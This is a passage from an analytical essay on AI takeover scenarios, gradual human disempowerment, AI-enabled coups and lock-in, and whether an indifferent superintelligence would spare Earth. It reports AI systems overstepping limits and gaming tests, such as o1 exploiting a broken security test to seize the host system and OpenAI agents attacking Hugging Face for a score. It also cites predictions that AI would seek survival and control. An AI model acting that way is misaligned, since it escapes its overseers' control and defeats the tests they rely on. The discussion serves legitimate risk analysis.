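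Nesov also uses "survival" in an unusual sense. He is concerned with "the future of humanity", which he defines as all the later developments and minds that grow out of present human civilisation. When pressed by a commenter, he agreed that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He wrote that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity". Greenblatt would call that extinction, as would most people concerned about whether their children would live.

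Nesov still favours a long pause in AI development over accepting the default. He expects the main danger of mass death to come earlier, while AI systems are still weak enough for humans to threaten them. He also sees little sense in settling for a small share of the universe within ten years when humanity might wait 1,000 years and keep far more of it.

### What to tell the public

If takeovers often leave survivors, it is wrong to warn the public that everyone will die. Shulman, the commenter who compared such warnings to exaggerated claims by climate activists, also worried that the prediction was convenient for Soares. Most people care more about their own survival than about the distant galaxies that matter most to Soares, so predicting near-certain death helps him win their support for a policy he favors for another reason. Shulman thought Soares should examine the prediction as carefully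 as he would if it were inconvenient. Otherwise, people could reasonably suspect that he had kept it because it was persuasive.

Soares denied that he was misleading anybody. He said every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would "count pretty squarely" as death. He accepted that there might be exotic exceptions, such as aliens restoring people after the AI had killed them, but saw no need to mention these every time. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

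This is a good reply to someone who thinks a brain scan sold to aliens counts as survival, but it doesn't answer Shulman's main objection, which is about living people who keep a small share of the world's resources. Soares considers that outcome unlikely, so whether his warning is honest depends on how unlikely he really thinks it is and whether he has good enough reasons for his confidence.

The same dispute has come up over Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In 2024 it published a communications strategy aimed at getting the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI says policymakers will act only if they understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". It rejects other groups' more diplomatic approach in favour of telling the truth as it sees it.

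Greenblatt thought it would be reasonable and honest for MIRI's leaders to say that a misaligned takeover will kill literally everyone if they considered this more than 75% likely. But he doubted they were that confident, and thought they had never properly answered the argument that an AI might spare people in exchange for something. A defender of MIRI's message set a stricter standard, and wouldn't say that AI is going to kill everyone while believing there was even a 10% chance that a small human population would survive. This person considered survival much less likely than that, but said that MIRI should change its message if that judgement changed, even if the new message was less punchy.

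By either standard, the defender of MIRI's claim could make it honestly, but Greenblatt couldn't, because he thinks extinction after a takeover is only about 25% likely. Both can be sincere, since they disagree about what an AI would do rather than about whether warnings should be true. The public still needs to know that they disagree. One reader of the comments under Soares's post was surprised to learn that many people there didn't expect everyone to die. The reader had thought it was accepted that everyone would die in more than 90% of outcomes from misaligned AI, and no longer knew what people meant by p(doom).

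## The view that the route matters because control can be lost gradually

Soares and Greenblatt disagree about what AI systems would do with people after seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control without such a seizure. AI systems would only have to become better and cheaper than people at most of what people do. If this is right, humanity could prevent every takeover and still end up with elections that change nothing and no way to regain control.

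### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well on the whole. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company, and the systems need people in order to run. The paper treats this dependence on people as the more important reason. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

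In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. People can buy coffee mainly because they are paid to work, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mainly because they are paid too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. An AI that did nearly all mental work better than people would leave them few tasks to move to. Companies that insisted on human supervision would lose business to faster rivals. Fewer people would spend years training for jobs they expected AI to do, which would make it harder for humans to take the work back.

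Culture depends on people in a different way. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most cultural content. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduced it easily.

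### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

A government that depends on wage taxes has a reason to educate its citizens even if it cares nothing about them. Suppose a school programme costs $1 billion and raises wages enough to bring in an extra $1.5 billion in tax. AI then takes over most jobs, and the wage gains from schooling fall to a twentieth of their former level. The same programme now brings in $75 million. The government can still pay for schools by taxing the profits of AI companies, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so.

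Kulveit and colleagues draw on history for this step. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens. People who pay no tax participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

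People without wages need another source of income, so the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an allowance. This deals with poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Having lost their economic power, they have only their political power to protect them, and that is weakening too.

Workers gain nothing by striking if nobody needs their labor. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grow. Citizens can still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI systems to explain existing laws and draft new ones.

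AI companies that supplied most of a government's revenue could lobby it for fewer limits on AI and pay for media that makes handing decisions to AI seem normal. Money can change both the laws that people expect to restrain companies and the public opinion they expect to restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing both. This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one system to weaken it in the others.

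The first steps of this case are better supported than the last. Zvi Mowshowitz endorses nearly the whole argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks whatever influence ordinary people have comes from their ability to rebel or refuse to work. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. And where citizens have lost influence because of oil money, the rulers have kept theirs. The comparison with oil states therefore supports the claim that most people could lose their say, but not that everyone could.

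### Earlier versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues build on several earlier warnings. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also thought training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these could eventually cause sudden breakdowns, so a decline that was slow for years could still end abruptly.

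In 2023 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more industrial version of gradual loss of control. In their scenario, companies automate their work to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those close deals faster. Eventually these companies supply one another and need humans neither as workers nor as customers. They then have no business reason to protect people, and they become harmful. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these.

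The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up. In her main scenario, as Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems manipulate people, make digital attacks and biological weapons more dangerous, extend surveillance, destabilise the economy and erode rights. No single harm is fatal, but together they leave society so fragile that a major shock makes it collapse permanently. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may lose their influence over the economy without such a collapse, even while the economy grows faster than ever.

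### What the route changes

None of the AI systems in the taxpayer case needs to be misaligned. The company's AI makes money, the tax office's AI collects revenue and the police's AI keeps order. Mowshowitz stresses that none of them has to disobey, revolt or conspire with the others.

There might also be no moment when anyone could sound the alarm. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with AI hasn't taken control of the future from anyone, and neither has a ministry that automates its payments. Each decision makes sense for whoever makes it, and those who refuse to automate fall behind those who do.

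The remedies are therefore largely political and economic. Kulveit and colleagues first want governments and researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. Governments and researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much popular content humans still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important industries. They also recommend social norms against AI systems that act too independently.

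Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests, and better forecasting to show voters where a policy would lead. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of humans and AI systems working for people. They admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of what such a society would look like.

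According to the paper, limits on AI are likely to be mostly stopgaps. A company or country that loses a lot of money because of a limit has a strong reason to evade it. If only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. One remedy, taxing AI to support people, would relieve poverty but make them more dependent on the state, which is one of the dangers the paper describes.

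Mowshowitz is even less hopeful. He asks what human overseers would add if they couldn't follow a decision and knew they would probably lose their jobs for slowing it down. An AI barred from owning assets could find a person willing to hold them for it. He also thinks it would be much harder to stop everyone from using powerful AI than to stop companies from developing it. If so, someone who accepts the argument about gradual loss of control may still prefer the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it would block both routes. Remedies aimed specifically at gradual loss matter most if companies build the systems anyway.

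### Whether people would let it happen

People might notice that they were losing control and fight back. Jedlička's main objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues is that they give the public too small a role. He thinks they are too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. All the feedback loops they describe make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist harmful changes. He describes five groups of social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

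He begins by noting that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a wave of layoffs caused by bad management could turn the public against AI if people believed AI was to blame.

Beliefs like this can lead to organised action. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and unions in the creative industries have bargained and gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow because many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals who are good at organising. He imagines them facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods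 depend on the industry.

Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over track width. Decisions about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, could have similarly lasting effects. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world. His last group of mechanisms is psychological. People who grow up with AI companions or carers may become attached to them, or come to resent them for limiting their freedom.

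Together these mechanisms lead him to the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a supposed threshold at which AI progress transforms the world. A social singularity is a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold. It could come first and prevent the technology from ever arriving.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could entrench those in power, and that decades of gradual decline might pass before any unrest. He concedes that he has not worked out when each mechanism would prevail. He does not rule out a sudden AI takeover, and he says humans could permanently lose control even while living peacefully alongside AI.

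His criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to explain how AI could help governments suppress it. But not all his mechanisms favour people. Attachment to AI and choices that are hard to reverse could just as easily speed up the decline, and differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up with the rest. His historical cases are also less encouraging than they look. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, even though employers then still needed human labour. Protest is likely to work best early, before governments and companies can do without the protesters.

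### Whether AI advisers would warn them

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a critic argues that a few people might keep their influence even if most lost it. Only dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can have a truthful superintelligent assistant that would warn them if their plans were about to leave them powerless. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make it easier to keep. The critic guesses that either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than aligned AI leaving every human powerless.

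The critic also objects on economic grounds that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition may force an owner to let AI run a business unsupervised, but it doesn't force the owner to give up the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could multiply until their pay barely covered their running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. As long as humans had most of the money, they would also decide which films, news and companions sold, so AI could not simply ignore their tastes.

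This exposes a gap in the argument, because someone can stop making decisions and still benefit from them. Mowshowitz replies that many people will deliberately make their AI systems independent, and that owners who take themselves out of every decision will soon lose control. Formal power can outlast real power. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. However, British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not because they failed to notice it slipping away, and a modern ruler with a good adviser would presumably resist too.

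Advice also helps only people who want to hear it. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct a more convincing version of the threat. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies form several competing blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. These customers come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own projects, even worthless ones. People who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's resources shrinks.

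The critic found this story more convincing than expected, but it requires AI systems to stay slightly misaligned, and they may not. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems might gradually solve the problem, or they might be hostile enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the ordinary danger of a takeover.

The critic also suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, when people will understand it better and have AI to help them. Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI for a solution might work, but he wouldn't rely on it, because by then people may have taken steps they can't undo, such as making extremely powerful systems available to everyone.

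The objection about advisers is persuasive for the few people at the top, who have power to protect and need agreement from only a few others. It is much weaker for everyone else. An honest assistant could explain to an unemployed accountant exactly how she was losing her influence, yet be unable to suggest anything that would work if she acted alone. If alignment succeeds, the gradual route is therefore more likely to end in rule by a few humans than in the loss of all human control.

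### Where the gradual route ends

If everyone loses control, Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible conditions for the people who remain. In the first, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of the world's wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

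In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them because other work pays better. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long in a world where they have lost control and AI systems compete so fiercely that none of them is in charge either. Greenblatt and Nesov hope that a superintelligence with even a slight regard for people would leave them a tiny share of its resources. An AI fighting off rivals might be unable to do that. Mowshowitz remarks that checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys, which survive because many people want them to and have resources to spare. If he is right,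 the gradual route could be deadlier than a takeover by a single AI that cared about humans a little.

How deadly a gradual loss of control would be depends on whether any institution could still protect people. Suppose keeping everyone alive costs 1% of what AI-run companies earn. A company that paid this voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't, but a tax on all of them would avoid this problem. People could then survive without holding power for as long as something enforced the tax. Mowshowitz expects such arrangements to break down under competition, because people would have no leverage to defend them. He supports this mostly with comparisons to other species and to weaker groups of humans, which make the danger plausible but don't show how quickly people would die or whether everyone would.

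Even on Mowshowitz's view, extinction could come long after humanity loses control. He quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought humanity might irrecoverably lose control within one to five years but that extinction was 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, and even considered it possible that humanity had already passed the point of no return when the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model freely available. People living through such a delay might be healthy and prosperous. They could easily mistake the years before extinction for a comfortable and lasting loss of power, or not notice that they had lost control.

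## The view that it matters who or what takes control

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kulveit disagree about how humans might lose control, but they all regard losing it as a disaster. Other people question whether human control is the right thing to protect. Some think more capable minds could deserve to inherit the future, or that people might live well under an AI that looked after them. Others fear obedient AI more than rebellious AI, because a handful of people might control it.

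### AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does well), asked listeners to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone. He wondered whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Humans had predecessors too, he said, and it is "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever.

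Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on their book's website. They also quote a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page reportedly expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

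Being human may well be a poor reason, by itself, for one mind to matter more than another. But it doesn't follow that whichever mind wins a struggle for resources deserves to win. Sutton's point about our predecessors has a similar gap, because the next replacement of one species by another isn't good just because such replacements have often happened before. His scenario also includes killing everyone alive, which would be a terrible wrong to those people whatever came afterwards.

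Matthew Barnett defends a gentler position, in which humans share the future with AI instead of giving it up. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he says he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future, as people do with children who don't share all their parents' values. He considers it "largely arbitrary", from an impartial point of view, to favour human values over AI values. He also strongly disagrees with the values of many humans but respects their legal rights. His position depends on the law continuing to protect the human share. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the law would do this once nobody needed human labour.

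### When a successor would be good enough

In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems people should be happy to see take over. He set aside what would happen to people on Earth and considered only what the AI would do with the rest of the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to create a future more than 90% as valuable as the one an aligned AI would create.

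He guessed, very tentatively, that the value of what an unaligned AI did for its own reasons would offset about 25% of the expected loss from failing to align it. He thought further reflection might move this figure to zero or above 90%. At 25%, an unaligned AI about which people knew nothing more would fall far short of his test. Handing it control would be better only if trying to build an aligned AI had more than a 75% chance of ending in extinction.

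Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI's welfare matters with whether its preferences are good. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. He expected this confusion to get worse as companies learned to build AI systems that seem sympathetic. People who think of AI as humanity's children imagine it spreading through the universe and making its own strange art, but Christiano found it just as realistic that an automated PepsiCo would spread and maximise something like profit.

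Christiano gives a deliberately outlandish example of an AI that might pass the test. Suppose researchers simulated evolution on a planet like Earth until it produced a civilisation, then gave that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would have evolved much as humans did, so they might use the universe about as well. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would give up control of its own world and gain control of another's. A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting another's world without giving up its own. Before handing over control, Christiano would therefore test whether the simulated civilisation was willing to make the same offer itself.

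One reader objected that such a test could be as hard as aligning an AI, because it means predicting aliens who are trying to predict other aliens. Another asked whether an AI that passed would just be an aligned AI. It wouldn't be aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, because it wouldn't be trying to do what humans wanted. But the second reader was right that people would still be judging it by their own idea of what is good.

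Christiano regarded a good successor as a fallback, preferring an aligned AI because it would give humans time to think about what they want. They could still hand over control later, but if they handed it over now, they couldn't take it back.

### A future with no audience

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that non-human minds matter, including minds that run on computer chips and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they describe a civilisation permanently locked into 21st-century human values as dystopian. But they expect an AI built in a hurry to create nothing worthwhile. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, they doubt it would want to fill the universe with other conscious beings who were doing well.

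Soares uses a parable to answer people who find it reassuring that an AI's goals would probably be complex. In it, a superintelligence burns every human and every alien child it can reach for fuel, then builds galaxies of puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training. By then it has taken itself apart to leave more resources for the shows, and they have "no audience". The shows are complex, because the puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody enjoys them.

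Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people who want a varied future have to be careful whom they trust with it. An AI that didn't value variety could use its head start to stop any other civilisation from arising nearby. They think humanity might one day welcome such AIs as neighbours, with safeguards in place, but shouldn't give one of them absolute power.

The parable illustrates this outcome but isn't evidence that it is likely. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* blames the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, for the belief that unaligned AI would create almost nothing of value. Barnett expects real AI systems to think much as humans do in many respects. So the two sides disagree mostly about what goals training would give an AI, and much less about whether non-human minds matter. Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky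 and Soares in doubting that an AI aiming at something else would create many worthwhile lives by accident.

Human control could also harm AI systems. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. If an AI has interests that matter, a company that retrains it or shuts it down at will may be wronging it. But this is at least as good a reason not to build such systems yet as it is to give them control.

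### Rule by an AI that cares for people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, doubts that humans can stay in charge of systems much smarter than themselves. At a conference in 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). He proposed that people stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*), saying "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025).

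Hinton can think of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. He expects most AI systems with a maternal instinct would keep it even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. Entrepreneur reports that he doesn't know how anyone would build this instinct into AI.

A baby controls its mother only in a loose sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, but it can't overrule her about vaccinations or where to live. People under a motherly AI couldn't correct or stop it, so they would have lost control however well it treated them. Hinton seems to accept this. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother". Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people might remain in the AI's care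 for ever.

Some political philosophers would say that people in this position were not free, even if they were happy. In the republican tradition, which has nothing to do with the American party, freedom is non-domination, meaning that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. On this view, an enslaved woman whose kind owner never gives her an order is still unfree, because he could start interfering tomorrow and she has to keep his favor. Robert Sparrow applies the idea to AI in the paper *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*.

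But power over other people isn't always domination. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and help their careers. It would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

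A caring AI that governed with people's consent could claim to be like the coach, but consent means much less if people can never withdraw it. Players can leave the team, and a club can sack a coach who starts to harm them. An AI government that people could dismiss might avoid domination, but then they wouldn't have lost control. The example is therefore a good defence of giving AI a lot of authority, but not of making that authority permanent.

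Someone could reply that unused power does no harm. On one view that Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless it benefits them, and a truly caring AI would meet this condition. Bales mentions that AI systems that respected people might set up institutions to limit what any of them could do. These could protect people from one AI that turned against them, as courts protect citizens from a corrupt minister, but would be little help if all the AI systems did so together.

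The republican objection survives these replies as a claim about freedom, but freedom isn't all that people care about. A father whose daughter is dying of a disease that the AI could cure may reasonably think the cure worth the loss of freedom. He might still want some way to dismiss the AI, because even a ruler who means well can be mistaken, and that reason doesn't depend on republicanism. A loving mother may push her son into the wrong career, but he can argue with her and eventually move out.

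### Obedient AI in a few hands

Even if developers solve alignment and AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them, most people could still lose all their influence. The research organisation Forethought has warned of this in work such as *AI-enabled coups*, which argues that a small group could use AI to seize power.

A coup normally requires many soldiers to turn out and many officials to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. With obedient AI, a president could order automated forces to arrest the opposition. The head of an AI company could have a hidden loyalty trained into the systems it sells to the army. Only a few people would need to know in either case. Forethought's researchers also worry about slower routes to the same result, in which economic inequality grows while AI makes it harder for people to understand what is happening.

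Dictatorships can end because dictators grow old or their followers lose faith, but rule through AI might not end this way. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would keep many digital copies of its founding values and correct any errors in them. For hard decisions, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that had never had a chance to change its mind, or take a majority vote among many copies. Loyal AI systems would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution.

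The argument assumes that the institution starts out with unchallenged military and economic power and that its AI systems are aligned with its values. It is about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and the same methods could preserve a liberal democracy. But if the argument is right, people living under a bad ruler could not count on outliving the regime.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish and cruel when they could get away with it, whereas developers work hard to reward AI systems for being honest and kind. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human.

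The average human doesn't try to seize the world, though, and presumably the average AI wouldn't either. The fair comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would try, and this can reverse which group has the better values. Suppose we score everyone's values out of 100, with humans spread evenly between 40 and 60 and AI systems between 20 and 100. The average AI scores 60 and the average human 50. But if only those below 45 would seize power, those AI systems would average 32.5 and those humans 42.5. These numbers are invented, but Davidson accepts the general point, because people know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what humans value.

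Davidson suggests that whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its goals than on whether it accepts limits on how it pursues them. Training might fail to make an AI accept human control but still make it care about people. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some may be vengeful or sadistic, though Davidson allows that a dictator with nothing left to fear might behave better. He also expects that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, although a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

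Davidson's case is weakest where he extrapolates from the pleasant manners of AI systems in early 2025. He acknowledges that developers may train later systems mostly on tasks such as programming, where automatic scoring rewards efficiency and persistence rather than kindness. An AI with those drives might use much of the universe for something worthless to humans. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score, 18 months after his note appeared, fit this description better than his picture of patient and selfless models. One attack doesn't show what they would do with absolute power, though. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and decided that a human takeover was probably better.

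A coup might also turn into an AI takeover. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use other humans to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. If the systems handed it over to the plotters, that would be good evidence that alignment was working, but everyone else would still have lost out.

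### What human control secures

When one person rules the world through obedient AI, humanity hasn't strictly lost control, because a human can still correct and stop the AI systems. For billions of other people this makes little difference. Three terms from Bales help describe their position. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so a single human dictator is enough to prevent it. The table applies these terms to four outcomes.

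| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and leave humans a comfortable reserve | Yes, even if they never interfere there | No | Yes |
| A caring AI governs people well for ever | Disputed | No | Yes |
| A cruel human rules through obedient AI | Yes | Likely for many people | No |
| Humans keep Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy | Only if AI systems could interfere on Earth | No | Largely |

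Bales also separates human disempowerment from AI empowerment, since AI systems could gain some kinds of power without taking any from humans. Domination is different, because nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated. But the power that AI systems are expected to seek is mainly the power to do things, which comes from money, energy and technology. Someone who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and powerful while leaving millions of patients better able to live as they want.

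Concluding that humans would lose out requires further assumptions. AI systems might want power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. That makes sense only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where an AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it no longer needs their work or has reason to fear them. The AI would also have to gain more from force than from trade.

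AI systems might also take the resources that people live on, as Soares fears. This could happen outside the Goldilocks zone, but it is most likely if the AI's goals are so far-reaching that more resources always help. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. He discusses only takeovers, so his doubts don't apply to gradual disempowerment.

He leaves open how bad disenfranchisement would be. If humans shared a society with a much larger number of AI systems that had moral status, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the say. He adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society, and whether to create one is the choice people face now.

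People who would welcome a successor, hope for a caring AI or fear a human dictator all value control for its results, which are respectively a universe full of worthwhile lives, good care and protection from tyrants. They disagree about whether control is also valuable in itself. If an AI were certain to govern well forever, someone who cared only about results would have no reason to want control back, but political thinkers in the republican tradition still would, because they believe people who live at a ruler's mercy are not free.

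## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alive

If an AI held all power, gave human welfare no weight and had nothing to fear from people, their survival would depend on how much it would gain by using up what they need to live.

### Why an indifferent AI would take both

In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues that an AI can collect both the Sun's energy and the Earth's, and will take each as long as it gets more out than it puts in. He is answering the common objection that Earth is so small compared with the rest of the solar system that an AI would leave it alone and mine asteroids instead. One commenter objected that burning plants and animals gives energy only once, while solar panels go on producing it. Another replied that the AI could burn the plants and animals first and then install the panels.

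Soares recalls that burning a square metre of living things gives about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. If that held for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would yield about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight. That would be useful to an AI still confined to Earth, but an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would get the same energy in less than half a millisecond.

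The collectors themselves would be deadlier. If they caught all the Sun's light, Earth would go dark and freeze, killing people whether or not the AI had any use for their bodies.

Earth's rock is more useful to an AI than its living things. An AI that needed building material and had not yet gone beyond the four inner planets would give up about half the available mass by leaving Earth intact. It could manage without Earth, since Mercury, Venus and Mars contain enough matter to cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with a layer nearly three centimetres thick. But an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to spare Earth if it could use more material.

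Industry might kill people before any of this happened. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible threat than the collectors. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses today. If industry started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year, after about 13 years it would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs. The average surface temperature would then rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C, which would kill people outdoors, though machines might still work.

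### Whether it would want everything

This argument assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. An easygoing AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this. He argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks training them on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious.

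His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found another fault that let it control the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

This shows that o1 was persistent, but it had no further use for the machinery once it had the text. A persistent AI may still have a goal that it can finish. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of Yudkowsky's essay, describes a program called HexHex that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for being likely to win, and once it is sure of winning, it doesn't try to take the shortest route. When they penalised long games, it either carried on as before or played worse.

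Yudkowsky's better argument, which doesn't depend on tenacity, is that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different desires, it will want the whole output of the Sun as long as a little more energy can always help satisfy one of them. Theorists have tried to prove that most goals would lead an AI to gather resources, but how much it would give up by sparing humans matters even if they are right.

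### How much sunlight Earth needs

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than half a billionth. This fraction is (R/2d)², treating Earth as a disc of radius R at distance d from the Sun. Yudkowsky uses it as the share of the Sun's energy an AI would give up by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth.

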